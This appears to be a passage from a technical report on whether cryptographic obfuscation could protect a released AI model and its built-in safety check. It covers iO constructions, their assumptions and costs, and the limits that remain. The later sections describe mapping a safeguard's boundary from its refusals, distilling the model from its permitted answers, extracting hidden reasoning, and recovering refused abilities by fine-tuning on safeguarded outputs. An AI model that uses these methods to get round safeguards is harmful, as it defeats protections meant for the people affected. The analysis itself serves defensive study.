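Earlier work had shown that LWE, SXDH and a local generator were almost enough. The missing piece was a generator that works on hidden numbers with only the single multiplication that a pairing allows. Jain and colleagues built one by doing most of the multiplying in public:

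1. They add the generator's seed to a set of LPN equations, which hides it, and publish the result.
2. Anyone can run the local generator on this hidden seed, with as many multiplications as it needs. The result is a hidden version of the right output, except for errors in a few scattered places.
3. A short secret list of corrections removes these errors while the output is being decrypted, using only one multiplication.

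The list has to be much shorter than the output, because otherwise the generator wouldn't stretch its seed. Suppose a million output values fill a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and only five need correcting. The correction grid has only five nonzero entries, so it equals the product of a 1,000 by 5 grid and a 5 by 1,000 grid. Together these contain 10,000 numbers instead of a million, and combining them takes one round of multiplication.

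### Fewer assumptions, and the problem of quantum computers

In 2022, the same three cryptographers published a construction that doesn't need LWE. In 2024, Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan also removed the local generator, replacing it with a second form of LPN. Fewer discoveries could break an obfuscator that relies on fewer assumptions, though it isn't necessarily faster.

These constructions all still use pairings, which a large quantum computer could break with Shor's algorithm, a fast quantum method for finding hidden exponents. This matters more for a released model than for many other uses of cryptography. A website can switch to a new scheme before quantum computers arrive, but an attacker who downloads an obfuscated SD in 2026 can keep the file and attack it with a quantum computer twenty years later.

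Lattice problems such as LWE are the obvious replacement, since nobody knows how to solve their unstructured forms quickly, even on a quantum computer. Gay and Pass attempted a version based only on lattices. A 2025 design by Cini, Lai and Woo combines NTRU, an older structured lattice problem, with a new variant of LWE. Other lattice designs, such as Diamond iO, rely on newer assumptions to gain speed.

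None of these yet meets the standard of the pairing constructions. *A Decade in Cryptography Research* (lakshmic5, 2026), an account of a July 2026 workshop in Berkeley, reports that assumptions proposed for quantum-resistant obfuscation since 2013 have proved vulnerable to attack. Yuval Ishai, one of the organizers, was fairly confident that such obfuscation exists, but said "the jury's still out" because cryptographers hadn't yet built it from "nice assumptions". At the workshop, Sahai urged cryptographers to be more open to new assumptions. This openness may be necessary for progress, but the failure of multilinear maps shows the risk of relying on new assumptions.

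### What the tenth power means

The conservative constructions nest several kinds of encryption. *Obfuscation* describes a design that runs one layer for every bit of an intermediate value several megabytes long, then puts the result inside another layer and runs that for every bit of the input. Buterin estimates the running time at "somewhere over" λ^10. The security parameter λ is the logarithm of the time needed to break the scheme, and designers usually set it to 100 or 120.

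If λ is 100, λ^10 steps is 10^20 steps, which would take about 3,200 years at a billion steps per second. If λ is 120, it would take about 20,000 years.

These numbers are a rough minimum, because λ^10 leaves out constant factors and the size of the program. Four more factors of 100 would raise the time to about 320 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe. Long inputs also take much more computation, because the proof, taken literally, requires λ to be larger than the number of input bits. The colour picture has 1,204,224 bits, and the tenth power of that is about 6 × 10^60.

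Buterin still sees some hope. He compares iO with SNARKs, short cryptographic proofs that were also far too slow around 2010 but became practical after years of improvements. He thinks researchers might eventually reduce the time to a day on a powerful graphics processor, which would be enough for some uses.

### AI mathematics and the 3-SAT algorithm

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard some problems are. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that an internal Claude model found the main idea with no human input. The security of iO also depends on assumptions that certain problems are hard, so the result may cast doubt on those assumptions too.

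The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether any choice of true or false values for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves at most three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables, trying every choice takes 2^n attempts. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0.

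Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Because √log n grows faster than log log n, the exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n. This growth rate is written 2^o(n), and it makes the hypothesis false.

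Subexponential security is a weaker claim than the hypothesis. It requires only that attackers need more than 2^(n^c) steps for some c, and c can be well below 1. The table compares the exponents for n = 1,000,000, ignoring hidden constants and using logarithms to base 2:

| Number of steps | Exponent of 2 |
|---|---|
| 2^n (trying everything) | 1,000,000 |
| 2^(n log log n / √log n) (3-SAT algorithm) | about 967,000 |
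| 2^(n^0.9) | about 251,000 |
| 2^(n^0.5) | 1,000 |
| 2^((log n)²) | about 397 |

To contradict security with c = 0.9, an attack would need an exponent below 251,000. The 3-SAT algorithm saves only about 3% of the exponent at this size. The saving grows with n, but the gap between n and n^0.9 grows faster, so the algorithm's exponent stays above n^0.9. The same is true for any c below 1 once n is large enough. *Running-Time Lower Bounds* (2026) discusses a hypothesis from 1990 that is closer to what cryptography needs. The hypothesis is roughly that no algorithm for a more general form of 3-SAT can reduce the exponent to the input's length raised to a fixed power below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it.

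### Checking the four assumptions

The algorithm applies most directly to the local generator. Each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed, so an attacker can turn it into a few short conditions on the seed. The algorithm could then find a seed of n bits in 2^(o(n)) steps. This doesn't affect the assumption Jain and colleagues make, which is only that finding the seed takes at least 2^(n^c) steps for some c above 0. It would contradict the stronger assumption that finding the seed takes at least 2^(cn) steps.

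The simple attack on LPN, choosing equations and hoping they are all correct, already takes far fewer steps than the 3-SAT algorithm would. The LPN assumption allows for attacks this fast.

For LWE, the attacker would first have to rewrite the equations as a 3-SAT problem. Each unknown is a large number with many bits, so the rewritten problem has many more variables than the original has unknowns. This increase more than cancels the algorithm's small advantage. Fortnow makes a similar point about other problems. For example, the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

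Researchers are already looking for more efficient translations. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which the cryptographer Nigel Smart had ChatGPT write, applies the new technique to Ring-LWE, a structured version of LWE, when every secret number is 0 or 1. The paper explicitly does not claim a practical attack. The attack's exponent is again smaller than n only by a factor related to √log n, so it doesn't contradict 2^(n^c) either. Hu's algorithm for unstructured LWE has an even larger exponent, about n/ln ln n.

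SXDH needs more care because Jain and colleagues assume a stronger form of it. Their version must hold against attackers who can take p^β steps, where p is a λ-bit prime and β is a positive constant. This is about 2^(βλ) steps, so the exponent is a fixed fraction of λ, as in the hypothesis that has just failed. A 2^o(λ) attack on SXDH would therefore make the assumption false as written. The 3-SAT algorithm doesn't directly give such an attack, because describing elliptic-curve arithmetic as a list of short conditions takes far more than λ variables. But Smart's paper relies on a theorem that also appears in a preprint about hidden exponents on elliptic curves, so someone is already working on this. Even if such an attack existed, assuming security only against attackers who take 2^(λ^c) steps and using larger primes would probably repair the construction.

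None of this makes the 3-SAT algorithm useful to an attacker today. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the 3-SAT programs engineers already use.

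### Lattice attacks and the limits of reassurance

Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices is a more serious result. CIRG gives its running time as n^O(log n), or roughly 2^((log n)²), when the number of structured components is fixed (last row of the table). For large enough n, this is below 2^(n^c) for every c above 0, so the affected problems no longer have subexponential security against quantum computers.

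The attack doesn't affect the construction by Jain and colleagues, which uses unstructured LWE and was never secure against quantum computers. It matters for designers who want quantum-resistant iO and choose structured lattices for speed. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) lists a standard based on NTRU among those whose strength cryptographers should reassess. An iO proposal that uses NTRU with the same kind of structure would need reassessing too. Because the attack is far from practical, Ryan advises people who use the current standards to change nothing for now.

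In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) sees no immediate threat but thinks the field shouldn't dismiss the result. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that such stress tests make cryptography stronger. That is true over the long run, because each failed attack is evidence for an assumption and each successful one removes a bad assumption. But this is less reassuring for a developer who has already released something that relies on the bad assumption.

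The published results may also be incomplete. According to Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the US government issued its December warning in response to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic that are separate from the lattice papers. As Zvi understands it, nobody has "cracked" encryption. But until the companies publish the details, outsiders can't check whether the findings affect any of the assumptions behind iO.

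Jain and colleagues note that if every problem in NP, the large class that includes 3-SAT, had an efficient algorithm, then iO would certainly exist. An obfuscator could then calculate the standard form that iO normally only imitates. But it could no longer hide a key, because attackers could efficiently work out the key from what the program does.

CIRG recommends that organizations combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and design systems so that a broken scheme is quick to replace. A developer could follow the first recommendation by combining several obfuscators, though this would make an already impractical program even slower. The second doesn't help with copies of SD that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't replace those.

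## Faster obfuscators, their newer assumptions and their measured cost

The most conservative constructions of iO would take longer than the age of the universe to run, so nobody has measured their running time directly. Two newer designs are faster but less conservative. Diamond iO still uses lattices, but its proof needs assumptions that cryptographers have studied for only a few years. Local mixing uses no lattices and scrambles a circuit by making a very large number of small rewrites.

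### What people have run

*Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (Apon, Huang and colleagues, 2014) presented the first working version of a cryptographic obfuscator, based on the 2013 design by Garg and colleagues. *Idea* (Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues, 2015) measured how much time and memory a 2013-style obfuscator needs and found it far from practical. The speed of these early designs matters less now because they needed multilinear maps, and attackers have broken many of the proposed maps.

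The measurements for the newer designs cover very small programs or single components:

| What ran | Input bits | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| One component of Diamond iO, computing on encoded bits (2017) | 128 | 0.64 s to evaluate |
| The same component, larger circuit (2017) | 1,024 | 9.4 s to evaluate |
| Part of Diamond iO (2025) | 4 | over 6 hours to obfuscate, 50 GB |
| One stage of local mixing, on a random circuit | 64 | 1,014 gates grew to 12,111 |

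The 2017 figures are older than Diamond iO. Sora Suegami and Enrico Bottazzi, two of Diamond iO's three designers, cite them in their project proposal, *MachinaIO*, to argue that practical iO is within reach. The circuits were trees of 127 and 1,023 gates, so each gate took between 5 and 9 milliseconds. An ordinary processor carries out billions of such operations per second.

The designers announced their first results in May 2025, in Suegami, Bottazzi and Park's *Hello, World*. The figures of six hours and 50 GB are second-hand and probably rounded, because they come from a podcast host's summary of an interview with the team (Zero Knowledge, *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*).

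The code was also incomplete. Suegami (2025) listed its limits that summer in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*. The code could do only the simplest kind of calculation on encrypted data, and it hid a single key instead of a whole program. It left out the last step, which turns the core construction into iO. The team had found that it could not prove one component secure, and Suegami warned that the security settings might be too optimistic. Only the new technique for handling input bits matched the theory exactly. The six hours therefore cover only part of an obfuscator, and a complete one with safe settings would take longer.

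The team belongs to PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation. PSE's 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, set a goal of obfuscating and running a program with at least 64 input bits by the end of September. Under another version of the roadmap, a concrete estimate of the hardware and time needed for such a program would also meet the goal. In August, the team's list of posts showed no 64-bit result, and it is unclear whether the team has reached the goal since.

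### Running a hidden program with Diamond iO

Suppose a developer wants to publish a program f that uses a hidden value z, such as a key or the description of another program. Users should be able to choose an input x and learn f(x, z), but nothing else about z.

**Encrypted computation.** The developer encrypts z with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) and publishes the ciphertext. Anyone can then compute an encryption of f(x, z), but can't read it. Publishing the decryption key would let users read f(x, z), but it would also let them decrypt z.

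**Decryption after the right computation only.** The user therefore carries out the whole FHE calculation on *encodings*. An encoding hides a value behind a mask, which is a secret number multiplied by a public one. Here is a simplified version in which the secret is 41. The developer multiplies each value by 100 and adds a small random error:

```
encode 2, public number 12:   41 × 12 + 200 + 3  =  695
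encode 3, public number 25:   41 × 25 + 300 + 1  =  1,326

add the encodings:            695 + 1,326        =  2,021
subtract the mask 41 × 37:    2,021 - 1,517      =  504   ->  5
```

Adding the encodings also adds their public numbers, 12 + 25 = 37, so the mask on the sum is 41 × 37 = 1,517. The developer gives out this mask and no other. A user who doubles the first encoding instead gets 1,390, and subtracting 1,517 leaves −127, which is useless. That result needs a different mask, 41 × 24. Each calculation leads to its own public number, so the developer can choose exactly one calculation whose result users can read. (In this example, anyone could divide 1,517 by 37 and find the secret. The real scheme uses large grids of numbers and relies on small errors to hide the secret, as in LWE.)

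A user can multiply two encoded values only if they already know one of them, so the design also needs FHE. The encodings contain the FHE-encrypted z, which users may see, and the FHE key, which is the only part that stays hidden. Decryption multiplies that key by numbers the user knows, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains in *Obfuscation (Part II)*.

The answer in the example still carries an error of 4. Attackers used leftover errors like this one to recover the secrets of the multilinear maps. Diamond iO therefore adds a much larger pseudorandom error to every answer. Before adding it, the scheme represents an answer of 0 as zero and an answer of 1 as a number halfway along the range of possible numbers. The added error is at most a quarter of the range, so rounding still gives the right bit.

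**Matrix products.** The user also needs encodings of x. The developer can't publish encodings of both 0 and 1 for each bit under the same secret, because subtracting one from the other would cancel the mask and expose the secret. Encoding every possible input separately would be safe but would take as much space as a full output table.

Diamond iO instead gives each input its own secret, which is a product with one factor per bit. In this example the starting number is 3:

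```
              bit is 0    bit is 1
first bit       × 2         × 5
second bit      × 7         × 4

input 00:  3 × 2 × 7 = 42       input 10:  3 × 5 × 7 = 105
input 01:  3 × 2 × 4 = 24       input 11:  3 × 5 × 4 = 60
```

With 64 input bits, 128 factors produce 2^64 different secrets. The real factors are matrices, which the developer publishes in a locked form. The user multiplies the right ones together to get both the mask for the final answer and encodings of x under the secret for x, without learning the secret.

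Diamond iO saves time at this step because it needs one matrix product per input bit, while the older route from functional encryption to iO had to run an entire encryption procedure inside another one for each bit. The locked matrices come from a multilinear map that cryptographers proposed in 2015. According to Buterin, running whole programs on that map turned out to be insecure, and Diamond iO uses it only to prepare the input.

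The construction so far protects only programs whose outputs look random. To protect a program C with ordinary outputs, the developer obfuscates a program that computes C(x) XOR H(x), where H is a hash function. The user calculates H(x) and XORs it with the result to get C(x). The proof for this step assumes an idealized hash function, as the proof for the hash-based password check did.

### What still takes the time

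In the June 2026 revision of *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) now estimate that matrix products make the step from functional encryption to iO at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times faster than the older method. This speedup applies only to that step. Decryption in the underlying functional encryption scheme, which includes the calculation on encodings, still requires the most computation.

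According to the paper, the improved step, computing the matrix products, takes less than 10^−31 percent of the estimated total running time, so everything else takes at least 10^33 times as long. If the matrix products took one nanosecond, the rest would take more than 30 million billion years on the same machine. The 2025 test could finish in hours because it left out most of this work.

Buterin calls Diamond iO's running time "planetary" instead of "galactic". He considers it infeasible today, but thinks a few more optimizations might make it practical for some uses. Judging by the ratio in the Diamond iO paper, those optimizations would have to be enormous.

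Errors also grow with each input bit, so longer inputs need larger numbers throughout. The team has designed a way to refresh the encodings partway through, which should keep this growth small, but one version of PSE's roadmap from spring 2026 lists it as not yet implemented.

### Evasive LWE and all-product LWE

The published matrices help users, and the proof has to show that they do not also help attackers. Suppose an attacker has two sets of LWE equations, SB and SP, that share a hidden S. The developer publishes a matrix K with small entries such that B × K = P. Anyone can use K to turn SB into approximately SP.

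*Evasive LWE* is the assumption that K has no other use. If SB and SP together look random, then SB still looks random to someone who has K. Hoeteck Wee and Rotem Tsabary proposed the assumption separately in 2022, and other cryptographers quickly adopted it. Brzuska, Ünal and Woo found in *Evasive LWE Assumptions* that papers were using significantly different versions, and they gave counterexamples.

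Diamond iO needs a *private-coin* version of evasive LWE, in which the random choices used to produce P stay secret. Abhishek Jain (not the Aayush Jain who worked with Lin and Sahai), Mathialagan and colleagues refuted every known private-coin version in *Simple and General Counterexamples for Private-Coin Evasive LWE* (2025). Their attack is "zeroizing", like the ones on multilinear maps, and they think it casts doubt on the reasoning behind the assumption. *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE* (Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, 2025) also gave the first attacks on versions in which the random choices are public.

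These counterexamples don't break Diamond iO, because each one uses matrices specially chosen to make K leak information, and Diamond iO uses different matrices. Suegami argued in 2025 that designers could block the recent attacks either by adding a rounding step or by requiring an honestly designed pseudorandom function. *Evasive LWE*, a preprint by Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, who themselves devised attacks, proposes countermeasures that mark out "safety zones".

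But the counterexamples do weaken the proof, because the June 2026 revision still lists private-coin evasive LWE among its assumptions. That assumption is false in general, so it can support the proof only if someone restricts it to a narrower set of matrices that includes Diamond iO's and excludes all the counterexamples. Narrowing the assumption brings it closer to assuming that Diamond iO is secure.

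The second assumption, *all-product LWE*, is new with Diamond iO. It is that the encodings for all 2^L inputs look random together even though their secrets share factors, as 42 and 24 in the example share 3 × 2. Suegami tried to derive it from ordinary LWE and succeeded for one part of the data but not for the encodings of the input. The paper explains why a 2019 attack on related constructions doesn't apply.

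That is much less evidence than there is for plain LWE, which cryptographers have attacked since 2005. All-product LWE is less than two years old. In 2026, PSE plans to work with academic cryptographers who would try to break both assumptions.

The team's first implementation also used Ring-LWE, a structured form of LWE, because it is faster. Anthropic's quantum algorithm has since weakened the case for Ring-LWE. Switching to unstructured LWE would avoid this problem but make the obfuscator slower.

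### How local mixing works

Mixed Boolean-arithmetic replaces small pieces of a program with equivalent ones, and analysts have tools that undo these replacements. *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* (Canetti, Chamon and colleagues) investigates whether the same basic idea could be secure with the right kind of circuit and enough random replacements.

These obfuscators use *reversible* circuits, which can also run backwards. A fixed set of wires carries the bits, and each gate either flips one wire or leaves it alone, depending on two others. Applying the same gate twice restores the original values. An AND gate isn't reversible, because three of its four inputs give 0. A long random chain of AND and OR gates therefore loses information until only a few outputs are possible, whereas a chain of reversible gates loses none and may behave like a good cipher, as Buterin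 (2026) explains in *Obfuscation (Part III)*.

Two gates can usually swap places without changing what the circuit does. If one gate changes a wire that the other depends on, swapping them requires an extra gate:

```
original             replacement
b = b XOR a          c = c XOR b
c = c XOR b          b = b XOR a
                     c = c XOR a
```

With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, both versions end with b = 1 and c = 1. They also agree on the other seven inputs. Local mixing makes replacements like this one repeatedly throughout the circuit. The developer has to prepare the program first.

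The first step is to make the circuit reversible. Buterin's example circuit uses eight gates to add two 2-bit numbers. Its reversible version has 16 gates and 14 wires. Four wires carry the input, and the other ten are helpers that must start with fixed values.

The second step, hardening, is needed because a user could start the helper wires with the wrong values or run the circuit backwards. Two programs that agree on every proper input might then behave differently, and iO's guarantee doesn't cover programs that behave differently. A hardened circuit changes nothing if the helper wires start with the wrong values, and it writes its output on separate wires. The current design adds another preparatory step, called gadgetization, to make up for weaknesses in the mixing.

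The mixing in the original paper has two stages. The *inflationary* stage replaces small groups of gates with slightly larger equivalent groups, which fills the circuit with redundant gates. The *kneading* stage replaces larger groups with equivalents of the same size to spread this redundancy so widely that nobody can find and remove it.

### Attacks on mixing and the evidence for it

Canetti and colleagues describe several ways to undo simpler versions. If the mixing only swaps gates whose order doesn't matter, an attacker can sort them back into a standard order. If it replaces pairs of gates that interfere with each other, it leaves recognizable clusters of extra gates. Inflation alone, such as turning many groups of two gates into groups of four, also fails because an attacker can look for groups of four that two gates could replace and shrink them again. Kneading is meant to prevent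 this.

Nobody has proved that kneading succeeds. Canetti and colleagues call their analysis "far from rigorous" and present the process as an exploration. They also point out that if a short series of small replacements could always turn one circuit into any equivalent circuit of the same size, that series would be a short proof that the two are equivalent. Most complexity theorists don't believe such short proofs always exist. So mixing probably can't reach every equivalent circuit, and its security depends on attackers being unable to tell which circuits it could have started from.

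The paper does contain a proof, but it concerns a different step. It shows that an obfuscator for *random* circuits would be enough to obfuscate every circuit:

1. The developer obfuscates a random circuit twice and attaches the second copy to the first in reverse. The second copy undoes the first, so the combined circuit does nothing.
2. The developer repeats this until the combined circuit happens to start with a gate from the real program, then deletes that gate. Since the whole circuit did nothing, the remaining gates must do the same job as the deleted one.
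3. The developer prepares a disguised version of every gate in the program in this way, joins them in order, and obfuscates the gates around each joint again.

The result would be stronger than ordinary iO. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) describes this as a worst-case to average-case reduction, in which the hardest programs become as easy to protect as typical random ones.

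This proof needs its own assumption, *split-circuit pseudorandomness*. Suppose someone cuts a program into two halves, adds a random scrambling circuit to the end of the first half, and adds the reverse of that circuit to the start of the second. They then replace each half with a long random circuit that does the same job, and join the two. The assumption is that nobody can tell the result from a single long random circuit equivalent to the whole program.

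The assumption extends a 1996 conjecture by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that random reversible circuits look like random shuffles to anyone who can only run them. Someone attacking an obfuscated program can also see its gates, so the new assumption could be false even if Gowers is right. Canetti and colleagues warn that if it is false, there might be no efficient way to show this, which would make the assumption unusually hard to test.

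Later work does not fill the gap. *How to Encrypt with Random Reversible Circuits* (Canetti, Luo and Zhang, 2026) shows that the assumption, together with iO, would give new forms of public-key encryption. This result gives people more reason to attack the assumption, but it is not evidence that the assumption holds. The quantum paper also builds on local mixing and leaves the design of secure rewrites to future work.

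Local mixing falls between heuristic and provably secure obfuscation. It has a precise security definition and a proof that reduces one problem to another, but the mixing itself is heuristic.

Buterin compares local mixing to the design of ciphers and hash functions, which also have no proof that breaking them would solve a famous mathematical problem. People trust the good ones because decades of attacks have failed. He calls local mixing a "wild and risky bet" on top of a "graveyard" of failed white-box cryptography. Its designers hope that AI can compress those decades of attacks and repairs into a few years. The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a cipher's designer can choose any circuit that mixes well, while an obfuscator has to preserve whatever the developer's program does.

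### From four bits to a language model

A language model with a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens needs 17 bits for each token, so a prompt of 100 tokens has 1,700 input bits. That is 425 times as many as the program in Diamond iO's test had. PSE's goal of 64 input bits would be enough for three tokens.

As with the earlier constructions, the proof requires larger settings for longer inputs. Sora and Enrico plan to use smaller settings than the proof requires until they build something for real use. With a 1,700-bit prompt, a developer would have to keep the smaller settings even in the released program, so the proof would not cover it.

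The network itself is an even bigger obstacle. A model with 3 billion parameters, like the one on Apple's devices, does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers takes about 300 gates, so each token needs about 900 billion gates. At 9 milliseconds per gate, the slower speed in the 2017 benchmark, one token would take about 260 years. Local mixing might be faster to run, but if the circuit grew twelvefold, as in the small test, each token would need about 11 trillion gates. That test covered only one stage on a random circuit, and the full process would add more gates.

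### Obfuscating only the last step

A developer may not need to obfuscate the network. Garg and colleagues showed in 2013 how to leave most of the work to FHE and obfuscate only a small program that decrypts the answer. Sora and Enrico base their plans on this design. For SD, it would work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts SD, including both A and D, with FHE and publishes the result.
2. The user runs the encrypted SD on a picture and gets an encrypted answer.
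3. The user's computer produces a SNARK, a short proof that it ran the encrypted SD correctly to get this answer.
4. The user gives the answer and the proof to a small obfuscated program that contains the FHE key:

```
Open(encrypted answer, proof):
    if the proof is valid:
        return the decrypted answer
    else:
        return nothing
```

The proof ensures that Open decrypts only refusals and descriptions that A has allowed. Without it, an attacker could use Open to decrypt D itself, or the result of running D without A. An attacker can still cut the encrypted A out of the file, but then can't produce a valid proof, so the answer stays encrypted.

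D also stays encrypted while it runs, so an attacker can't simply copy it from memory. Only Open needs obfuscation, and it can stay the same size however large D is.

The design extends iO from a small program to a large one but does not strengthen iO's guarantee. A developer who wanted to prove that nobody could remove A would still need to show that some equivalent program lacks D's knowledge of people.

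It also leaves three large overheads, the first of which is FHE. At the slowdown *OML* estimates, each picture description that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. The user would also have to store an encrypted model that is probably much larger than the original.

The second source of overhead is producing the proof, which has to cover the entire FHE calculation rather than the much smaller original one. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) lists a practical way to do this among the components still missing.

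The third drawback is the length of Open's input. Sora and Enrico say that proofs based on lattices take more than 10 KB, or about 80,000 bits. Open has to read the whole proof, so its input is about 47 times as long as the 100-token prompt and 1,250 times as long as PSE's 64-bit goal. The encrypted answer makes it longer still. The design shrinks the program that needs obfuscation but greatly lengthens its input, and long inputs are what current obfuscators handle worst. Proofs based on elliptic curves can be much shorter, but a quantum computer could forge them. PSE planned to work on checking proofs inside an obfuscated program from the last quarter of 2026 into 2027.

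Suegami and Bottazzi propose obfuscating only once, to create a single program called "root iO" that many applications could share. Several parties could create it together, and it would stay secure if at least one of them were honest. A model developer could then release a new version of a model without obfuscating anything again. But the design is for private applications on Ethereum and relies on the network's validators, the computers that confirm its transactions. A model that has to work offline would need a different version of the design.

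## What users can still learn by running the program

Suppose cryptographers solve every problem of efficiency and security, and a developer can release SD as a virtual black box, so that the file reveals nothing beyond its answers. Users can still choose inputs and read the answers, since that is the point of releasing the program. They can do this as often as they like on their own machines, where the developer can't see their inputs.

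### Mapping the check from its refusals

Every answer labels a picture as accepted or refused. With enough labels, a user can start to work out where A draws the line.

How many answers this takes depends on what A computes. The easiest case is a linear function, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant. Here is one with two weights, in a program that shows the score:

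```
input (0, 0)    score 2    constant       =  2
input (1, 0)    score 6    first weight   =  6 - 2  =  4
input (0, 1)    score 9    second weight  =  9 - 2  =  7
```

After three queries, the user can predict the score of any input, such as 4 × 3 + 7 × 5 + 2 = 49 for (3, 5). A linear function with 100 weights and a constant has 101 unknowns, so 101 queries are enough to recover it, one with all zeros and one for each weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a linear function of these numbers takes 150,529 queries to recover, or less than two days at one query per second.

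SD shows only whether A accepts, which slows the user down but doesn't protect the check much. Suppose A uses the function above and refuses any input that scores over 30. The user starts at (0, 0), which A accepts, and raises the first number until A refuses, just above 7. Starting again from (0, 0) and raising only the second number leads to a refusal just above 4. These two points determine the line between accepted and refused inputs. With 100 weights, the user needs 100 such points. Halving the search range 20 times locates each point to within about a millionth of the original range, so finding all 100 takes about 2,000 queries.

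A user could collect a billion outputs of a pseudorandom function and still be unable to predict the next one. A trained person detector reveals more. Its boundary is far too complicated to reconstruct exactly, but a user could train an imitation of A on its labels, and the imitation would show roughly which inputs A rejects. So even perfect obfuscation hides the criteria only if they are hard to learn from examples.

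A developer could make the labels less useful by having SD return a vague description instead of a refusal. Users would then be less sure which pictures A had refused. But honest users would have the same difficulty, and some would rely on a bad description without knowing it.

### Training a copy on the permitted answers

Users can learn a lot about D from the answers it is permitted to give. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called *distillation*. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but competitors can use it too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls distillation adversarial when someone systematically uses a model's outputs or reasoning, without authorization, to help build or improve another model.

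The companies that run the largest models say this happens on a huge scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
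| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic attributed a later, much larger campaign to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts between May and July 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is roughly 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with about 700 in the earlier campaigns. A joint warning from three US security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies and describes distillation as the core of how they develop AI.

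These reports all come from one side of a commercial and political dispute, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. They document how much data the user accounts collected but not how good the resulting models were. Still, companies would be unlikely to send a competitor 151 million queries if the answers were useless for training.

OpenAI ran a more controlled test for *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI trained some copies of a "student" model on the exact reasoning that a stronger model writes out before it answers. It trained other, initially identical copies on the summaries and final answers that users normally see. The students trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

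A perfectly obfuscated program could hide D's working and output only the answer, just as a server can. But people also try to get models to repeat their hidden reasoning in the answer, and the program has to output whatever D outputs. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in an OpenAI test of such attempts, the success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. On a server, 0.2% is a strong result, because the company may close the account long before an attempt succeeds. Someone with a private copy can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance, they would have even odds of at least one success after about 350 attempts.

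An attacker with a private copy also doesn't need fraudulent accounts, but does have to pay for the computing. If the program is obfuscated, that cost could be D's best protection. Suppose obfuscation slows D by a factor of 1,000, the low end of *OML*'s estimate for encrypted computation, so that a one-second description takes 1,000 seconds. Collecting 16 million descriptions would then take one machine about 500 years, or 1,000 machines about six months. But anything that makes obfuscation fast enough for ordinary users also makes copying faster.

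### From permitted answers to refused ones

A copy of D doesn't include A. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) criticizes companies for releasing distilled models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. But a copy trained on SD's permitted answers has been given no descriptions of people, so the absence of A matters only if the copy can do what A would have blocked.

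Sometimes it partly can. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's permitted answers closed about 40% of the gap between the two on refused tasks, while answers from more distant subjects helped much less. The percentage compares three scores:

gap closed = (copy − starting model) / (unrestricted model − starting model)

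If a starting model scored 20 at describing people, D scored 80 and the copy scored 44, the copy would have closed 24 of the 60 points between the starting model and D, or 40%. The 40% figure comes from eight tasks in one scientific field, with models from 2024, so the number for a scene describer would probably differ. Still, the result shows that refusing dangerous requests can leave a good part of the dangerous ability exposed.

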